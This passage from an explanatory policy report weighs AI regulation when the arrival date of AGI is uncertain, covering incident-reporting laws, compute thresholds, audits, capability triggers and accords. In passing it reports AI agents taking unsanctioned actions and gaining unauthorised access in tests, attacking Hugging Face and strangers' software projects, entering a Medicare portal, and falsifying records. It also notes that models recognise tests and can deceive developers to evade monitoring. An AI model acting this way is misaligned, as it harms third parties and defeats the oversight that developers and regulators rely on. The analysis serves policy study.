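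Counting incidents can't settle that dispute. Suppose agents cause 100 small incidents a year. If one in 1,000 of them grew into a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one would be about 10%, but if one in ten million did, it would be about one in 100,000. Nobody can estimate that fraction, because there has been no AI catastrophe to compare with the small incidents.

Even the rate of small incidents depends heavily on test conditions. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models never did. Anthropic found unauthorised access in only 0.004% of the runs it reviewed. Mythos 5's rate in AISI's tests was about 5,000 times that, largely because AISI tested one hard task with the internet open, while Anthropic counted many different tests. AISI therefore says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

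Ordinary failures can also be mistaken for AI incidents. After outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators found a software bug, a shortage of network capacity and a fault linked to the installation of a router. If regulators treated every unexplained failure as a sign of loss of control, they would soon record many false alarms.

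For regulators, the most useful fact about the incidents is that none of them required AGI. The models involved were still unreliable at much of the work people do, and Anthropic's models used techniques that any security student knows. An official who expects AGI in 2029 has the same reason as one who expects it in 2080 to care whether companies isolate and monitor their test agents. Evidence about a specific danger can justify a specific rule while the date of AGI is unknown.

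The same evidence only partly supports broader rules. It makes it harder to assume that the chance of a very costly AI disaster is below 0.1%, the level below which the $1 billion rule in the earlier calculation was not worth its cost. It does not come close to showing that the chance is above 20%, as the $200 billion rule required. Officials could judge the risk better if they learned of incidents sooner. Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it, and the Australian government is now considering whether to make such reports compulsory.

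## Rules that do not depend on an arrival date

California requires companies to report AI incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws defines AGI or mentions when it might arrive. A company's duties begin when it trains a large enough model or learns that something has gone wrong. Australia is still deciding whether to make incident reports compulsory.

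| Rule | Main tools | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Compute threshold, risk assessment, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure, incident reports, registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
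| Illinois' SB 315 | The same, plus yearly audits | Registration from 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, in the US Congress | Federal rules that would limit state ones | Bill, under revision |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditors | Signed on 29 September 2026, not legally binding |

### Disclosure and incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased models from theft. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. About every three months, they must send the state's Office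 of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Otherwise, officials might learn nothing about a powerful model that a company uses internally for months before release.

These rules suit a regulator who doesn't know how dangerous AI is, because they don't require any official to decide that. A committee of the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. However, each company writes its own framework, so it could comply even if it set its danger thresholds so high that no model ever reached them.

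Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The term covers four things:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury.
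- Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury.
- A model's deception of its own developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

On a plain reading, companies would not have had to report most of the 2026 incidents. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. Only the last clause might apply, because some of the agents falsified records, but lawyers could dispute whether that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The agent that entered the Medicare portal would probably fall outside the definition. The definition therefore leaves out most of the small incidents that officials could learn from.

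The EU's Code of Practice, discussed below, has a wider definition. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. But the underlying AI Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may not apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) copies California's definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed amendments in March. The legislature also created an office within the Department of Financial Services. The largest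 developers will pay for the office and must register with it every two years. It can write further reporting rules, so officials could ask for more information about incidents without waiting for another act. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, New York's does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Under the EU AI Act, the same company could owe up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million. If reporting an incident would cost it $10 million in lost business, and officials would discover a concealed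 incident 20% of the time, the expected fine for concealment would be up to $200,000 in California and up to $120 million in Europe. A company that cared only about money would therefore report the incident in Europe but conceal it in California.

The public will learn less than officials, because California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California will publish a yearly summary without company names starting in 2027, and New York will do the same starting in 2028.

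None of the three state laws requires companies to report how much of their AI research is done by AI. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in ability. They think companies may be reluctant to share such figures unless others do too, because rivals and regulators could use them, so governments or the industry would have to arrange for all companies to report in the same way.

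### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Companies can estimate how much compute a model will need before they train it, when nobody can yet test its abilities. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford training runs large enough to reach it. But compute is becoming a worse guide to ability.

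The first is better algorithms. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be matched with 10^25 in about two years, or in one year if they become ten times as efficient. In either case, a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. It will also cover developers further and further behind the leaders, whose training compute grows about tenfold every 18 months.

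Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer, which uses compute after training. California counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not for running the finished model. Changing the software around a model can also improve its performance. When ARC Prize did this for GPT-6 Astra, the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort rose 36 points, a gain that no measure of training compute would reflect.

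The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as test scores and the number of users, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. A developer above the threshold can also try to show that its model poses no such risk. In California, the threshold is part of the legal definition, and only the legislature can change it. The legislature conceded in the act that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and require another law.

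Compute is most useful as an easy way to decide who must test their models, but it is a poor measure of danger and a poor basis for limiting what companies may build.

### Assessing a danger nobody has proved

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even if developers think loss of control is unlikely, they must consider how people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

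A developer collects evidence, including its own tests, published research and incident reports. It then works out how the harm could happen and estimates how likely and severe it would be. It compares the result with risk levels it has defined in advance, leaving a margin for error, and must not go ahead with the model until it judges the risk acceptable.

For most of these dangers, the Code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. This is a much better question than when AGI will arrive, because the company defines the level itself, the event is usually near, and officials can later compare the estimate with what happened. After several years, they would have a track record for each company.

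The process can't fill gaps in scientific knowledge. Engineers can use past cyberattacks to estimate the risk of another, but they can't observe how often a model capable of escaping human control would try to. They have to rely on tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests. Each company also decides how much risk is acceptable, so two careful companies could assess similar models and reach opposite conclusions.

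Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to challenge those conclusions. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the European market. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The European Union has postponed other parts of the Act, including its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

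### Independent audits

Someone has to check that companies do what their documents describe. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first in the United States to require an outside auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The lead auditor signs a report that covers the company's compliance and internal controls and explains the audit methods. The company publishes a redacted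 copy within 30 days.

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. If the framework allows the company to release a model that gives detailed help with cyberattacks, the company can release it and still pass the audit. The company also chooses and pays the auditor and can hire another the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, as it does in financial auditing.

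Licensing the auditors would help with this. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee them, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing would not solve the shortage of people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them.

The audits' start date of January 2028 also matters. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown nearly tenfold by then. A regulator who expects AGI by 2030 would have at most two years of audits before it arrives.

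### Capability triggers

A capability trigger imposes a duty once a system shows a specified ability. Companies adopted such triggers before governments did. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of ability and the safeguards required at each. The company promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several dangers.

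GPT-6 Astra showed how safeguards can be triggered without agreement about AGI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted access to the model's strongest cyber abilities because it had decided in advance what that finding would require. Brockman's talk of "the AGI era" two days later triggered no safeguards.

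The same example shows the weakness, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response. Companies can also withdraw a promise when it becomes hard to keep. When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, it said it would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

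The argument that a pause by one developer would only help less careful rivals has some force, and it is a reason for governments to apply the same trigger for a pause to every developer. Under California's law, the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the state can enforce a commitment only until the developer changes it.

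Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed policy response. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but government policy has barely changed. Officials find it hard to specify in advance which ability will matter, and experts disagree about what an ability means once a system has it. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. For example, the ability to find software flaws is much more dangerous if few organisations have installed the fixes.

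This is a good objection to triggers that prescribe an answer, such as banning any model that passes a certain test, but a weaker one to triggers that require a company to do something before it proceeds. For example, regulators could require that a model able to break into a defended network stay isolated and be tested by an outside team before release, then decide what else to do. Such a trigger has to take effect early enough for the safeguards to be in place when the ability appears.

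### Voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

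Companies can make an agreement like this quickly. The six companies signed less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, while Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. Companies can also promise things that officials don't yet know how to write into law. And because rivals sign together, none has to bear the burden alone. Anthropic objected to having to do so under its old pledge.

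A voluntary safety promise fails when a company loses more by keeping it than by breaking it. California's legislators saw this problem when they found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". When one company breaks its promise, the others have less reason to keep theirs.

State law could make the accord partly enforceable. If a company copies its promises under the accord into the framework it publishes in California, the attorney general can fine it for breaking them. A false statement about complying with the framework is also a violation.

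### Review dates and sunset clauses

A regulator who expects to learn more can write a review date into the rule. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. New York's new office must propose updates to its state's law every year from 2028, and the Illinois emergency agency must do the same from 2029.

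These reviews produce only recommendations, so the old threshold stays if the legislature is busy or divided. The reviews are also slow compared with AI progress. At the recent rate, AI's time horizon grows about eightfold a year.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. This makes a strict rule easier to accept for people who doubt it is necessary. But opponents can wait for it to expire, and companies have less reason to invest in complying with a rule that may disappear. None of the provisions described here for California, New York or Illinois has an expiry date.

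The best-known recent proposal for an expiry date would apply it to an override of state AI laws. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would override those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A temporary override is less risky than a permanent one, because states would regain their powers if the federal rules proved too weak. But AI might change a great deal in those three years, so the expiry date would offer protection mainly if progress is slow.

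Federal law may yet override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the order, the White House's legislative framework and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement are not statutes. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The text of that version is not yet public.

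Industry groups object to a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The revenue figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The objection to a patchwork is stronger for the 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 as a whole than for the three laws on frontier models, which share the same compute threshold, revenue limit and definition of a critical incident, often word for word. The Illinois law "largely tracks" the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Companies still face different deadlines, registrations and audits.

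### Testing by public bodies

Every rule described so far depends on officials who can tell a good assessment from a poor one. The UK AI Security Institute sometimes tests models before release. The United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Commission has an AI Office. Their tests are useful on any timeline because they provide evidence about present dangers and would be the first outside check on a much more capable system.

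Sarma and colleagues argue that security tests have to happen before release, which requires companies to trust testers with their newest models. Britain has no law on frontier AI that obliges companies to give this access, so its institute depends on their cooperation, and a company could refuse access to the model that most needs testing. Public testers can also cause harm, as the British institute found in July when agents in its own tests attacked strangers' software projects. Testers need the same isolation and monitoring that they recommend to companies.

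The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to pool evidence across countries. Its 40 members summarise research for governments once a year but don't recommend policies. The summary helps states that have no testers of their own, and the panel's definition of loss of control helps officials in different countries use the term to mean the same thing. But the panel can't inspect models, and a yearly report will always be out of date on the newest systems.

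### When the arrival date drops out

Sarma and colleagues consider some policies worth having whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, public testing and international forums. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that AGI will arrive soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it will not. They ask officials to state such assumptions openly and plan to revisit them.

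They would base security policy on demonstrated abilities and labour policy on observed economic effects. They add that officials should plan security around the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, because both take years to produce results and stopping and starting wastes money.

The advice on labour holds only if governments prepare support for workers before layoffs begin. If AI automated a wide range of office work quickly, people might lose their jobs faster than governments could set up larger unemployment payments and retraining programmes, which take years to legislate and organise. Governments can decide later how much to spend.

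A small extension of the earlier cost-benefit condition shows why a capability trigger doesn't depend on a date. Let a be the probability that a dangerous ability appears in the next few years, and q the chance that it then causes a catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards. The safeguards cost c and prevent a fraction r of the loss L. A rule that requires them only once the ability appears has an expected gain of

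a × (q × r × L − c)

As long as a is above zero, the sign of this expression depends only on the part in brackets, so two people who disagree about when the ability will appear can still agree on the rule. A rule that imposes the same safeguards immediately has an expected gain of a × q × r × L − c, and the sign of that gain can depend on a.

Suppose the loss is $10 trillion, the safeguards prevent 10% of it, q is 2% and c is $10 billion. The safeguards then save $20 billion on average if the ability appears. Suppose also that testing for the ability costs $100 million. One regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the ability will appear in this period, and another thinks the chance is 60%.

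| Rule | Expected gain at 5% | Expected gain at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required when tests find the ability | $0.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| The same safeguards required now | Loss of $9 billion | $2 billion |

Both regulators gain from the trigger. If the tests miss the ability half the time, the first regulator's expected gain falls to $0.15 billion, but she is still better off with the trigger.

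Delay is a bigger problem. If companies take so long to build the safeguards that the safeguards prevent only 4% of the loss instead of 10%, they save $8 billion but cost $10 billion, and the trigger is no longer worth having. The second regulator would then prefer to require the safeguards now. The argument for a trigger therefore depends on having the safeguards ready beforehand, which is one reason for people who expect AGI late to pay for safety research anyway.

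### Two regulators go through the list

Marta doubts that AGI will arrive before 2050. Jonas expects it by 2030. They have the same powers and budget, and both have read about the incidents of 2026. This is what each would probably adopt:

| Measure | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Compute threshold to decide who must report | Yes | Yes, with power to add smaller models |
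| Assessment of severe risks, including loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audits | Yes | Yes, and auditors should test the models too |
| Safeguards triggered by dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes, with the safeguards built in advance |
| Public institute to test models | Yes | Yes, and much larger |
| Regular review | Yes, yearly | Yes, every few months |
| Help for workers who lose jobs to AI | Prepare now, spend when the data show losses | Expand now |
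| Licence before training a frontier model | No | Probably |
| Pause or prohibition | No | Depends on how dangerous he thinks AGI is |

Marta has good reasons for her first seven answers that don't depend on AGI, because the systems behind the 2026 incidents were far from it. This is true even of assessing loss of control, which she might otherwise hesitate to support. Jonas wants the same measures sooner and on a larger scale, so the two could pass one law together while disagreeing about its budget.

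The two regulators agree because both think the cheap measures work at least a little. Someone who thinks that reports go unread, or that compliance costs will drive small firms out of business, could reject the upper part of the table whatever arrival date they expect.

A licensing rule is different because it burdens every developer immediately. A company must get approval before it trains or releases a model, and officials can refuse. If AGI is decades away, Marta would be delaying useful products for years to prevent a danger that does not yet exist. She also doubts that officials could judge a model before it is trained, when they would know little about it except its planned compute. Jonas answers that it may be too late to refuse once a model is dangerous, so he would accept some unnecessary delays.

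People disagree more about pauses and prohibitions, partly because they disagree about how dangerous AGI would be. A person who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will be safe has no reason to stop it. Someone who expects it in 2060 and is sure it would be fatal might support a treaty now, because treaties take a long time to negotiate and a ban on something nobody can yet build would disrupt little. Jonas can't answer from a forecast of the date alone, because he also needs a view about the danger.

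The strongest proposals try to specify exactly what they would prohibit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes preventing the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. He would set hard limits on the compute used to train and run AI, and require safety guarantees before anyone develops the most dangerous systems. Developers of such systems would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. He argues that enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Companies could still build powerful tools that remain under human control.

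Liability would be the easiest part for Marta to accept, because a developer who harms nobody pays nothing in damages. The limits on compute have the same problem as the reporting thresholds, but with worse consequences. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the limit two years from now would be as capable as one trained today with nine times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would gradually prohibit models that people already use.

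Aguirre's case for urgency also depends on when AGI arrives. He writes that the idea of AGI being decades away is "no longer tenable" to the vast majority of experts, but surveys don't support this claim. The median estimate among the 2024 AI Impacts respondents was 2042, and half of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI in 2050 or later, even assuming it comes this century. His case would be stronger if it rested on the danger of such systems and the time an international agreement takes.

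Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties have supported proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but it is unclear how they will approach AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Trump has said he will not slow AI down, and he can veto whatever they pass. Reporting duties, audits and funding for testing are the most likely to become law, because people with very different forecasts of when AGI will arrive can vote for them.
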